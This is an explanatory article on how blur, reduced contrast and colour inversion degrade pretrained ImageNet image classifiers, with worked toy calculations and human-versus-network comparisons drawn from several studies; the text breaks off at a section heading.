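# How blur, contrast change and colour inversion affect pretrained ImageNet classifiers

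## The classifiers and the three alterations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Since the early 2010s, classifiers have usually been neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. These networks are highly accurate on photographs like those in their training set, but some simple changes to a picture sharply raise their error rate. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels "Persian cat" but labels "toy poodle" after a small amount of blur.

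Researchers have used three alterations to study the effect: blur, reduced contrast, and colour inversion, which turns a photograph into its negative. Blur and low contrast are common faults in photographs, often because the lens is out of focus or the light is poor. Negatives are rare in practice, but they are a useful test because inversion changes most pixel values by a large amount while leaving every outline in place.

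### ImageNet

Most of the networks in these experiments were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. Classifier research uses a subset selected for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the subset was assembled. It has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 images per class. Researchers measure accuracy on a separate validation set of 50,000 images, 50 per class, and the organisers withhold the labels of another 100,000 test images. According to ImageNet (2017), the data have not changed since 2012.

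Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several objects. The organisers obtained the labels by paying workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to vote on whether a candidate image contained a given object. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels.

Many of the classes are narrow. For instance, 120 of them are dog breeds, and confusing two breeds counts as an error, even though a person would just say "dog". The standard measure is top-1 error, the share of images on which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong. Random guessing would give a top-1 error of 99.9%. Some studies also report top-5 accuracy, the share of images on which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring ones. This measure is more lenient when a network picks out a second object in the picture.

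### What a convolutional network computes

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A typical input of 224 × 224 pixels therefore contains about 150,000 numbers. The scale used below runs from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

The basic unit of the network is a neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the result through a nonlinear function. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels of a colour image has 27 weights and one bias. Sliding it across the image produces a grid of numbers, which are high wherever the patch matches the pattern of the weights. Each layer has many filters, and their grids are the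 input to the next layer. VGG-16, which several of the experiments use, has 13 convolutional layers followed by 3 layers without weight sharing, and 138 million parameters in total.

The usual nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear operation. Many networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small window, so that filters in later layers cover a larger part of the image.

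Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a further step that many later networks include. Just before the ReLU, the network subtracts a mean μ from each filter's output z and divides by a standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

y = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

During training, μ and σ come from the small batch of images that the network is processing. After training, they are constants estimated from the training data. Ioffe and Szegedy chose this so that the output for an image would depend only on that image. The network therefore subtracts the same μ and divides by the same σ whether a photograph is crisp or washed out.

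The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to 1. A standard ImageNet classifier has no "don't know" option, so even a blank grey image gets a label.

Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, over many images, to reduce the difference between these probabilities and the correct labels.

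### Testing a pretrained classifier

A pretrained classifier is a network whose weights were fixed by earlier training. To test one, researchers download the weights and confirm that the network reproduces its published accuracy on ordinary images. They then run altered copies of the images through it without further training, keeping the original labels. Since only the alteration differs between the two runs, any rise in error comes from it.

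Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned this procedure into a protocol for ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted images. They discourage training on the test corruptions, because a network trained on them would appear more robust than it is. They do allow common training methods such as random cropping and mirroring. The description "trained on clean images" is therefore slightly loose. Two of the four networks that Dodge and Karam tested were trained with small random colour changes, and photographs collected from the web differ in sharpness and lighting.

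### The three formulas

In this literature, a corruption is a fixed alteration that researchers choose without considering the particular network they are testing. Each of the three alterations has a short formula, where x is a pixel's old value in one colour channel and x′ is its new value.

**Contrast.** x′ = m + a(x − m)

Here m is a grey or mean level and a is the contrast factor, between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the image is unchanged, and at a = 0 it is a uniform grey. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) first converted the images to greyscale, then set m to 0.5 and used eight contrast levels from 100% to 1%. Dodge and Karam describe the same operation as blending the photograph with a grey image.

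**Blur.** x′ᵢ = Σₖ wₖ xᵢ₊ₖ

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using positive weights that sum to 1. In Gaussian blur, the weights decrease with distance following a bell curve, whose standard deviation, in pixels, sets the strength of the blur. The formula above covers a single row, but on a photograph the average runs over both dimensions.

**Inversion.** x′ = 1 − x

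*On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) defines a negative as the image obtained by replacing each value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − x in every pixel and colour channel. The contrast formula gives the same result for m = 0.5 and a = −1, so a negative has the full contrast of the original with the sign reversed.

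A row of four pixels with the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 shows how the three alterations differ. It contains one edge, a step of 0.6 from dark to light. The table gives the row after each alteration. The contrast change uses a factor of 0.3 about 0.5, and the blur uses weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, repeating the end pixels so that they have neighbours on both sides. The third column gives the output of a filter with weights −1 and 1, which subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. The last column gives that output after batch normalisation and the ReLU, with an invented stored mean of 0.1 and standard deviation of 0.2, γ = 1 and β = 0.

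| Version | Pixel row | Filter output | After normalisation and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0.6, 0 | 0, 2.5, 0 |
| Contrast factor 0.3 | 0.41, 0.41, 0.59, 0.59 | 0, 0.18, 0 | 0, 0.4, 0 |
| Blur | 0.2, 0.35, 0.65, 0.8 | 0.15, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.25, 1, 0.25 |
| Inversion | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, −0.6, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Lowering the contrast reduces the central step in pixel value from 0.6 to 0.18. Blur spreads the step over three gaps between neighbouring pixels, leaving a step of 0.3 at the centre. Inversion changes the original step from 0.6 to −0.6.

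The last column shows the fixed layer's output. Low contrast reduces it to 16% of its original value, although the step is still 30% of its original size, because subtracting the stored mean of 0.1 removes a larger share of the smaller step. If the network recomputed its statistics on images that all had this low contrast, the mean would be 0.03 and the standard deviation 0.06, and the output would return to 2.5. Inversion reduces this filter's output to zero. A second filter with the opposite weights, 1 and −1, would now give a positive output where it gave none before, so the next layer can still receive information about the edge. Whether the later layers then produce the same label depends on what they learned in training, which a calculation on four pixels cannot determine.

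The alterations also differ in how much information they destroy. Inverting an image twice restores it exactly. Lowering contrast is also reversible except for rounding, which matters when contrast is very low. At a contrast of 1%, every value lies between 0.495 and 0.505, so an image file with 256 brightness levels has only four left to represent the whole picture. Blur averages away fine detail that is hard to recover in practice. The blur in the example is mild, about as wide as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.7 pixels. Dodge and Karam used standard deviations from 1 to 9 pixels.

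### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Research on "robustness" covers two quantities that are easy to confuse. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a formula for each. Let f be the classifier, let x and y be an image and its correct label drawn from a distribution D, and let C be a set of corruptions. Corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

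In words, it is the probability that the network labels a corrupted image correctly, averaged over the corruptions. Adversarial robustness is often written as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Here δ is a pattern added to the pixels, and b is a small limit on its size. The minimum means that an attacker picks the most damaging pattern within the limit.

An attacker normally needs the network itself, or a substitute for it, to find such a pattern. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) describes one of the simplest methods, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that does. This calculation is specific to one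 image and one set of weights, whereas a blur is the same operation whichever network receives the result.

The attacks in that study also shifted pixel values by smaller amounts, between 0.005 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the four-pixel example, blur shifts the two central pixels by 0.15, the contrast change shifts every pixel by 0.21, and inversion shifts every pixel by 0.6.

Laugros and colleagues tested whether training a network to be robust to common image alterations also makes it robust to adversarial attacks, and vice versa. They used a small version of ImageNet with five broad classes (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish) and scored each network by dividing its accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones. The score against the gradient sign attack was 0.02 with or without training on ten common alterations, which included blur and low contrast. Networks trained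 on adversarial images had average scores of 0.84 or 0.85 over the ten common alterations, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary network. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

That holds for the average but not for each alteration. In their results, adversarial training raised the score under blur from 0.78 to between 0.91 and 0.94, but lowered the score under reduced contrast from 0.87 to between 0.73 and 0.78. A single robustness figure can therefore hide opposite effects under blur and reduced contrast, at least on this five-class task.

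### Whether people still recognise the object

Both formulas treat the label of the original photograph as correct, however strong the alteration. But enough blur makes any photograph featureless, so an error counts as a failure of the network only if people can still recognise the object. Researchers therefore have to measure how well people recognise the altered photographs.

Few people can tell apart the 120 dog breeds among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so Geirhos and colleagues grouped some of the classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. This grouping is known as 16-class ImageNet. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of the 16 categories. For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within each category and took the category with the highest total as the answer.

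An earlier experiment with the same 16 categories shows why the human measurement is necessary. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, found that VGG-16 was right only 17.5% of the time at 1% contrast, but people were right even less often, about 6.25% of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing.

Inversion raises a further complication because colour sometimes helps define a class. Hosseini and colleagues asked ten people to match negatives of traffic signs to the correct type of sign, and their accuracy was less than two percentage points lower than on the ordinary images. However, traffic signs have distinctive shapes. Hosseini and colleagues caution that inversion may change the correct label in a dataset with many closely related classes, such as ImageNet. This might happen with two dog breeds that differ mainly in coat colour.

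## Blur: four pretrained networks tested on 10,000 ImageNet images

Dodge and Karam described their 2016 experiment as the first large-scale test of deep networks on natural photographs distorted in several ways and to varying degrees. The networks lost much of their accuracy when images were blurred or noisy, but little when contrast was lowered or files were compressed.

### The networks and the distortions

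Dodge and Karam tested four networks pretrained on ImageNet. The Caffe Reference network is an implementation of AlexNet, an influential 2012 design, with 5 convolutional layers, 3 fully connected layers and 61 million parameters. VGG-CNN-S has the same number of layers but smaller filters in the first layer, and 102 million parameters. VGG-16 is much deeper than either. GoogLeNet has 21 convolutional layers and applies filters of several sizes in parallel, but has only 7 million parameters.

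To save computing time, the researchers randomly chose 10 validation images from each of the 1,000 classes and made altered copies of these 10,000 images. Besides blur and contrast, they tested noise, which adds a random number to each colour value of each pixel, and the JPEG and JPEG2000 file formats, which discard some detail to save space.

| Distortion | Settings | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
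| Gaussian blur | standard deviation 1 to 9 pixels | large fall, even at moderate blur |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation 10 to 100 | large fall, to below 20% on average at 90 |
| Lower contrast | blend with grey, in steps of 0.1 | small |
| JPEG | quality 2 to 20 (100 is the original) | fall begins below 10 |
| JPEG2000 | peak signal-to-noise ratio 20 to 40 (higher is closer to the original) | fall begins below 30 |

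All four networks showed this pattern, and VGG-16 did best under every distortion. Blur and noise do the most damage, although blur removes fine detail and noise adds it. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, later found that a network retrained on one still did poorly on the other.

The 2016 paper plots accuracy as curves and gives few numbers in the text. *DeepCorrect* (Borkar and Karam, 2017) reports numbers for a similar test with Gaussian blur of 1 to 6 pixels. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell from 56.9% on the original images to an average of 23.1% over the six levels of blur. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a newer network with 18 layers, fell from 69.1% to an average of 38.4%.

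The ranking of the distortions depends partly on the settings, since there is no common unit for comparing a blur of 3 pixels with a contrast factor of 0.5. The contrast settings run all the way to uniform grey, where any classifier can only guess, so the result for contrast is best read as applying to moderate reductions. Human recognition could serve as a common scale, but this experiment did not measure it. Dodge and Karam say only that people can still easily recognise the photographs at a noise level of 90.

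### What a small blur removes

VGG-16 labelled the Persian cat "toy poodle" after a blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. With added noise, it labelled the cat "chow-chow", another dog with a thick coat. The label stayed correct at low contrast and after JPEG compression.

A short calculation shows why a blur of 2 pixels affects a picture of fur so differently from low contrast. Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ multiplies the contrast of a striped pattern that repeats every P pixels by

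exp(−2π²σ²/P²)

With σ = 2, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep only 0.7% of their contrast, so they nearly vanish. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep 29%, every 16 pixels 73%, and every 32 pixels 93%. Individual hairs disappear, but the ears, the eyes and the outline of the head remain visible. Lowering the image's contrast scales the contrast of all these patterns by the same factor, so the balance between fine and coarse detail does not change.

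Dodge and Karam suggested that blur is so damaging because it removes textures, and that the networks may depend on specific textures to classify an image. They did not test this. Blur also softens narrow parts and fine outlines, so the fall in accuracy could come from either loss or both. Later experiments, described below under texture and shape, separated these effects.

### How blur passes through the layers

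Dodge and Karam also compared VGG-16's filter outputs for the sharp and altered images of the cat. Blur changed the outputs of the first convolutional layer only slightly, but those of the last a great deal. Noise produced many extra responses even in the first layer. They concluded that small changes in the first layer grow into larger ones in later layers.

A tiny invented network shows how this can happen. One first-layer filter responds to fine detail and another to coarse shapes. In the next layer, neuron A subtracts the coarse response from the fine one, neuron B does the reverse, and each applies a ReLU to its result. A's output times 50 is the "cat" score, and B's output times 50 is the "poodle" score. Both scores then go into a softmax.

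| Version | Fine filter | Coarse filter | Neuron A | Neuron B | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Contrast factor 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Blur | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Blur lowers the fine response by 20% and the coarse response by about 2%. This makes the coarse response the larger of the two, so neuron A switches off, neuron B switches on and the label changes. Halving the contrast changes the first layer much more, but it reduces both responses in the same proportion, so the label stays the same and the network only becomes less confident.

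If a network of this kind has no bias terms or stored means, shrinking all its inputs by the same factor also cannot change its top label. Lowering the contrast has nearly this effect on the inputs to VGG-16, because an average colour is subtracted from each image first. But VGG-16 has bias terms, so this only partly protects it. In the sample images that Dodge and Karam examined, the probability of the correct class fell as quality declined, whatever the distortion.

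The weights in the example are chosen to make the difference grow, and other weights would shrink it. There is also little evidence that the difference grows in VGG-16, since Dodge and Karam showed the filter outputs for one photograph and gave no numerical measure.

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) made a more systematic comparison in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, though they again illustrated it with a single photograph. After each of VGG-16's five max pooling steps, they recorded which filters had positive rather than zero output, then counted the mismatches between the sharp and blurred versions. They found differences at every step, including the first. Their blur was somewhat stronger, and their count treats a weak response the same as a strong one, so the two findings can both be correct. Even so, the findings give little reason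 to think that the early layers are unaffected by blur.

Borkar and Karam tested individual filters in AlexNet by replacing a filter's output for the blurred image with its output for the sharp one and measuring how much accuracy rose. In the first layer, the half of the filters with the largest gains were mainly edge detectors, most of them insensitive to colour. Filters that respond to coloured blobs mattered less. Restoring the outputs of the most affected half of the filters in any one layer recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy. Blur therefore affects filters unevenly, as in the invented network, where the fine filter lost far more than the coarse one.

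### Gaussian, defocus and motion blur

Gaussian blur, with its bell-shaped weights, only approximates the blur a camera produces. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into the shape of its opening, usually a disk. Movement during the exposure smears each point along a line, or along an irregular path if the photographer's hand shakes.

These blurs remove different detail. Horizontal movement over 8 pixels removes vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, because each average covers exactly one light and one dark stripe, but it leaves horizontal stripes unchanged. Defocus averages over a disk, so it acts equally in all directions. It removes stripes that repeat about every 1.6 times the disk's radius, while slightly finer stripes partly remain, but with light and dark swapped. A Gaussian weakens finer stripes more and never swaps light and dark.

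Vasiljevic and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of blur on VGG-16. They scaled the ImageNet validation images to 384 pixels on the shorter side, blurred them, and rescaled them to 256 or 512 pixels before running the network. The table gives some of their top-5 accuracy results.

| Blur, in pixels at the 384 scale | Rescaled to 256 | Rescaled to 512 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 90.8% |
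| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5% | 66.9% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0% | 22.5% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 4 | 62.4% | 19.8% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 8 | 17.4% | 3.4% |
| Horizontal motion, length 8 | 83.3% | 71.5% |
| Vertical motion, length 8 | 82.5% | 69.2% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 44.8% |

A disk blur of radius 8 spreads light as widely as a Gaussian blur with standard deviation 4, and the two give almost the same accuracy at the 256 scale. At least for this network, the width of a round blur seems to matter more than its exact profile.

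Under the Gaussian blur of 4 pixels, the network's accuracy is 62.4% at the smaller scale and 19.8% at the larger one, where the same blur covers twice as many of the network's input pixels. Enlarging a blurred photograph removes no information from it, and the network handles sharp images equally well at both scales, so missing information cannot explain most of the errors at the larger scale. Vasiljevic and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that brief further training on blurred images, covered in a later section, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

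The network's wrong answers came with low confidence. It spread its probability over many more classes when the image was blurred, so a program using it could detect the problem and ask for another photograph.

Real lenses produce less regular blurs than a disk. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, simulated several lens faults, including coma, which gives each point of light a comet-like tail, and astigmatism, which stretches it. They matched the size of these blurs to a disk and tested 70 ImageNet networks, some of them much newer designs than VGG-16. Accuracy still fell, by almost 65 percentage points for an ordinary ResNet-50 under the strongest astigmatism. Both the size of the fall and the ranking of the networks varied with the shape of the blur. Müller and colleagues concluded that disk blur is a poor guide to how well a network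 will perform with a real lens. They add that blur across a whole real photograph would usually be weaker than their strongest settings.

### People and networks on the same blurred images

Dodge and Karam (2017) gave people and networks the same task in a follow-up, *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*. Fifteen people recruited through Mechanical Turk sorted photographs into ten of ImageNet's dog breeds, such as dalmatian and basenji. They first studied 250 sharp examples, which they could consult again during the test. The test used 200 other photographs, half with Gaussian blur of 2 to 10 pixels and half with noise of 40 to 200. Dodge and Karam used noise as high as 200 because people in a pilot still did well at 100.

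The researchers first showed each photograph at its strongest distortion. If the participant chose the right breed, the researchers counted the photograph as correct at all weaker levels too. If not, they showed it again later with less distortion. They tested VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50 with the same procedure, after replacing each network's last layer with one trained to choose among the ten breeds.

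People scored 92.9% on sharp images, excluding one participant who scored 8%, and the networks did about as well. On blurred and noisy images, people were far more accurate than the networks, even when the networks had extra training on the same distortion. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks lost it faster under noise. At high distortion, the networks without the extra training assigned most images to one or two breeds. The networks' mistakes correlated only weakly with people's.

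The procedure inflates accuracy at the weaker levels, because every wrong answer is followed by another attempt. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would be right 10% of the time at the strongest level, but would reach 41% by the fifth. People may also have had an advantage because a photograph returned only after a wrong answer, so anyone who remembered it could rule out their earlier choice. Neither problem affects results at the strongest level.

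Dodge and Karam (2017) repeated the comparison in a laboratory with eight participants (*Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*). Each image appeared for a tenth of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move. The task was easier, with eight distinct classes, such as elephant and flamingo, from Caltech101, a smaller collection. Participants scored 99.3% on sharp images.

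Networks adapted to the eight classes using only sharp images did far worse than people on distorted images. Networks also trained on distorted images came close to human accuracy at most distortion levels, but people still did better at the strongest ones. Dodge and Karam note that colour alone may be enough to identify such simple classes, and that a harder set might reveal a larger gap between people and networks. The concern about colour applies particularly to blur, which leaves large areas of colour, such as a flamingo's pink body, mostly intact.

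## Low contrast: people and networks compared in the laboratory

Dodge and Karam tested low contrast on networks but not on people. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with pretrained networks on low-contrast images and on images altered in eleven other ways. People did slightly better than the networks at low contrast. Their lead was larger under blur, and there was almost no difference when only the colours changed.

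### The laboratory procedure

Participants sat in a dark room with their chin on a rest. In each trial, they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, a photograph for 200 milliseconds, and a noise pattern (the mask) for another 200. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of the 16 categories. The networks compute their answer in a single forward pass, whereas signals in the brain also travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones. The short exposure and the mask limit this feedback as far as possible, which makes the comparison fairer.

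The study consists of 82,880 trials, with three to six people per experiment. The contrast experiment used greyscale photographs at 100, 50, 30, 15, 10, 5, 3 and 1% contrast. Three people completed the version used for the main comparison, and each saw 160 photographs per level, ten from each category. If a person's true accuracy at a level is 50%, the standard error of their score is about 4 percentage points, so small differences between people and networks are uncertain. All the participants were students, and one was also an author of the study.

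The networks were GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already learned from the original version of every test image. This probably raised their accuracy, especially on unaltered photographs. It cannot explain why people did better on altered ones, and their lead might well have been larger on photographs the networks had not seen.

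### People and networks under twelve alterations

| Alteration | What it does | Lead of people over networks |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | removes colour | almost none |
| Opponent colours | replaces each colour with its opposite at the same brightness | almost none |
| Low contrast | moves every pixel towards grey | small |
| Power equalisation | gives all images the same balance of coarse and fine contrast | small |
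| Phase noise | shifts the wave patterns that make up the image out of alignment | small |
| Uniform noise | adds a random number to each pixel | larger |
| Blur | removes fine detail | larger |
| High-pass filtering | removes coarse shading | larger |
| Rotation | turns the image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | larger |
| Eidolon distortions (three versions) | scramble the image's structure | larger |

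The researchers produced opponent colours by converting each photograph to a format with one channel for brightness and two for colour differences, reversing the sign of the two colour channels, and converting back. Light areas stay light and dark areas stay dark, unlike in a photographic negative, so the networks' good results on opponent colours do not show that they can handle negatives.

In the 2017 version of the study, removing colour lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, VGG-16's by 3.8 and GoogLeNet's by 2.9. Three people lost 1.9 points on average. Geirhos and colleagues found the fall statistically significant for each network but not for any of the people. However, they tested each network on seven times as many images as each person, so they could detect smaller changes in the networks. One person lost 3.9 points, more than VGG-16 or GoogLeNet did. The results suggest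 that AlexNet depends on colour more than people do, but the comparison is less clear for the other two networks.

The blur experiment used Gaussian blur with standard deviations of up to 40 pixels, on images scaled to 224 pixels across. The larger human lead agrees with Dodge and Karam's results for dog breeds. In tests by Vasiljevic and colleagues, VGG-16's confidence could reveal a blurred photograph, but in this experiment ResNet-152 became more confident again at the strongest levels of blur, even though its answers were poor. A program that relied on low confidence to ask for another photograph could therefore miss the most blurred ones.

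These networks date from 2014 and 2015. A follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), compared newer models with people on 17 sets of altered images. People again saw each image only briefly, and the best models matched or exceeded their accuracy on most of the sets.

### Accuracy as contrast falls

The 2018 paper plots accuracy at each contrast level but does not give the numbers in its text. The 2017 version gives some numbers for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. The 2018 total of 82,880 trials includes the 39,680 from 2017, so the two versions report the same human results for contrast but test different sets of networks.

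| | 100% contrast | 30% contrast | 1% contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91–94% | 80.5% | about 6% |
| VGG-16 | 91–94% | 89.9% | 17.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 91–94% | 81.7% | about 6% |
| AlexNet | 84% | 70.0% | about 6% |

The figures for 30% contrast come from the noise experiment, which included images at that contrast with no noise added. That experiment used JPEG files, while the other two columns come from PNG files, which keep every pixel value. In a contrast test with JPEG files, people scored 86.6% at full contrast, so the fall from 86.6% to 80.5% is probably a better estimate of their loss than the larger fall in the table.

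VGG-16 did better than people at 30%, 3% and 1% contrast. Geirhos and colleagues concluded in 2017 that people outperformed AlexNet and GoogLeNet at low contrast, but not VGG-16. The small human lead reported in 2018 therefore depends partly on which networks the researchers chose. They also changed how they converted ImageNet classes into the 16 categories. In 2017 they used the category of the single most probable class instead of adding up the probabilities within each category.

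The file format affected the comparison too. Switching from JPEG to PNG raised VGG-16's accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points over the eight contrast levels, GoogLeNet's by 3.3 and AlexNet's by 1.6. JPEG stores weak patterns roughly or not at all, and most patterns in a low-contrast photograph are weak. People also did better with PNG, by 2.7 points, but they were repeating the test with the same photographs about six months later, so practice may have helped. No other experiment in the 2017 study showed a noteworthy difference between the formats.

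### The drift towards a few categories

As images became harder to recognise, the networks gave a few of the 16 answers more and more often. The researchers measured this with the entropy of the responses:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all answers that went to category i. Using all 16 categories equally often gives an entropy of 4 bits, using only four equally often gives 2 bits, and always giving the same answer gives 0. The test contained equal numbers of photographs from every category, so a perfect score would give 4 bits. Random guessing would too, so entropy measures preference for certain answers rather than accuracy.

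The entropy of people's answers stayed close to 4 bits even when they were often wrong, while that of the networks' answers fell under low contrast and most of the other alterations. The 2017 study gives the clearest figures for noise. At one strong level, AlexNet classified 92% of the images as "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 classified 62.5% as "dog". Even if VGG-16's remaining answers had been spread evenly across the other categories, its entropy would have been only 2.4 bits.

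The favoured categories varied with the network and the alteration, and they were not simply those with the most training images. ResNet-152, for example, favoured "bottle" under strong noise and "dog" or "bird" under phase noise.

Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks can make different mistakes even when they are about equally accurate. At contrast levels where their accuracy matched, their errors were similar when accuracy was high, but differed significantly when it was about 48% and 21%.

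A network could give more varied answers if it chose categories at random in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always choosing the most probable one. In the 2018 study, this sharply reduced accuracy. Under moderate noise, a ResNet-50 that matched the entropy of people's answers in this way was less than 10% accurate, compared with 75% for people.

### Why lower contrast can change a label

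The section on blur mentioned that shrinking all the inputs by the same factor cannot change the top label of an idealised network, one with no bias terms or stored means. The proof starts with a single filter. Let z be the image after the network has subtracted a grey level from every pixel, and suppose the contrast change is centred on the same grey. A contrast factor of a then turns z into az. A filter with weights wₖ and no bias gives

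Σₖ wₖ(azₖ) = a Σₖ wₖzₖ

so its output shrinks by the same factor. The ReLU preserves this, because max(au, 0) = a · max(u, 0) for any positive a. So does max pooling, since the largest of several numbers is still the largest after all of them shrink by the same factor. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that every class score is a times its original value. The highest score remains the highest, and the label does not change.

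The network does become less confident. At a contrast factor of 0.3, scores of 2, 1 and 0 shrink to 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the highest probability falls from 0.67 to 0.44. The argument holds only for positive factors, so it does not cover inversion, where a = −1 and the ReLU sets different values to zero.

Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) proved this property in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* and tested it on ImageNet. They trained one ResNet-50 with bias terms and one without, then multiplied the inputs by various factors. The table shows some of the top-1 accuracies.

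| Factor | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% | 73.8% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| 0.1 | 47.3% | 73.8% |
| 0.05 | 21.8% | 73.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 73.8% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 percentage points and made the network immune to the scaling. The test isolates the effect of scaling because the researchers multiplied the inputs directly, without mixing in grey. They evidently did not round the results to 256 brightness levels either, since accuracy was still 73.8% at a factor of 0.0001, where rounding would have erased the image.

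A bias changes the outcome because it stays the same size when the image's contribution shrinks. Suppose the "cat" score for a photograph is 4a and the "dog" score is 3a + 0.5, where a is the contrast factor and 0.5 is the bias. At full contrast (a = 1), "cat" wins by 4 to 3.5. At a contrast factor of 0.3, "dog" wins by 1.4 to 1.2.

Batch normalisation with stored statistics has a similar effect. If a filter's output is z at full contrast, the layer's output at contrast factor a is

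y = γ(az − μ)/σ + β = a(γz/σ) + (β − γμ/σ)

The first term shrinks with contrast, while the second is constant and acts as a bias. For example, with a stored mean of 0, a stored standard deviation of 0.3, γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer normalises a response of 0.6 to 0.6/0.3 = 2.0. At a contrast factor of 0.3, the response falls to 0.18, which the layer normalises to 0.6. If the network re-estimated the standard deviation on images at the new contrast, it would get 0.09, and the output would return to 2.0.

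In this example, the fixed standard deviation does harm only in combination with a constant term. Without one, the output is 0.6, which is still exactly 0.3 times the original. With β = −1, the output is 1.0 at full contrast but −0.4 at a contrast factor of 0.3, and the ReLU sets this negative value to zero. Re-estimating the standard deviation restores the output to 1.0, but only if the images used for the new estimate all have about the same low contrast. A later section reports how much accuracy this recovers in real networks.

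Constant terms may also explain the drift towards a few categories. As the contrast factor a approaches zero, the network's scores approach those it gives to a blank image, which do not depend on the photograph. A network without biases gives every class equal probability on a blank image, but Geng and colleagues found that several ordinary networks strongly preferred certain classes when the input was all zeros. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not directly account for the similar drift under noise, which does not shrink the image towards a blank.

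At very low contrast, the choice of grey also causes a departure from the idealised case. Geirhos and colleagues reduced contrast by moving pixels towards 0.5, but the average brightness of their photographs was 0.454. If a network subtracts 0.454 from every pixel, its inputs at 5% contrast lie between 0.021 and 0.071. The network then receives a faint picture plus a uniform offset about as large as the picture's whole brightness range. The offset affects only filters whose weights do not add up to zero.

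The other is rounding, which leaves about 40 brightness levels at 15% contrast and 14 at 5%. VGG-16 still did better than chance at 1% contrast, where only four levels remain, so even those images retain some information about the object.

Human vision adjusts to contrast through contrast gain control, which takes into account the average contrast around each part of the image. Geirhos and colleagues suggested building a similar mechanism into networks, or normalising each image's contrast before classification. In the idealised case, normalisation would undo the change in contrast, apart from rounding errors.

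### Why studies disagree about contrast

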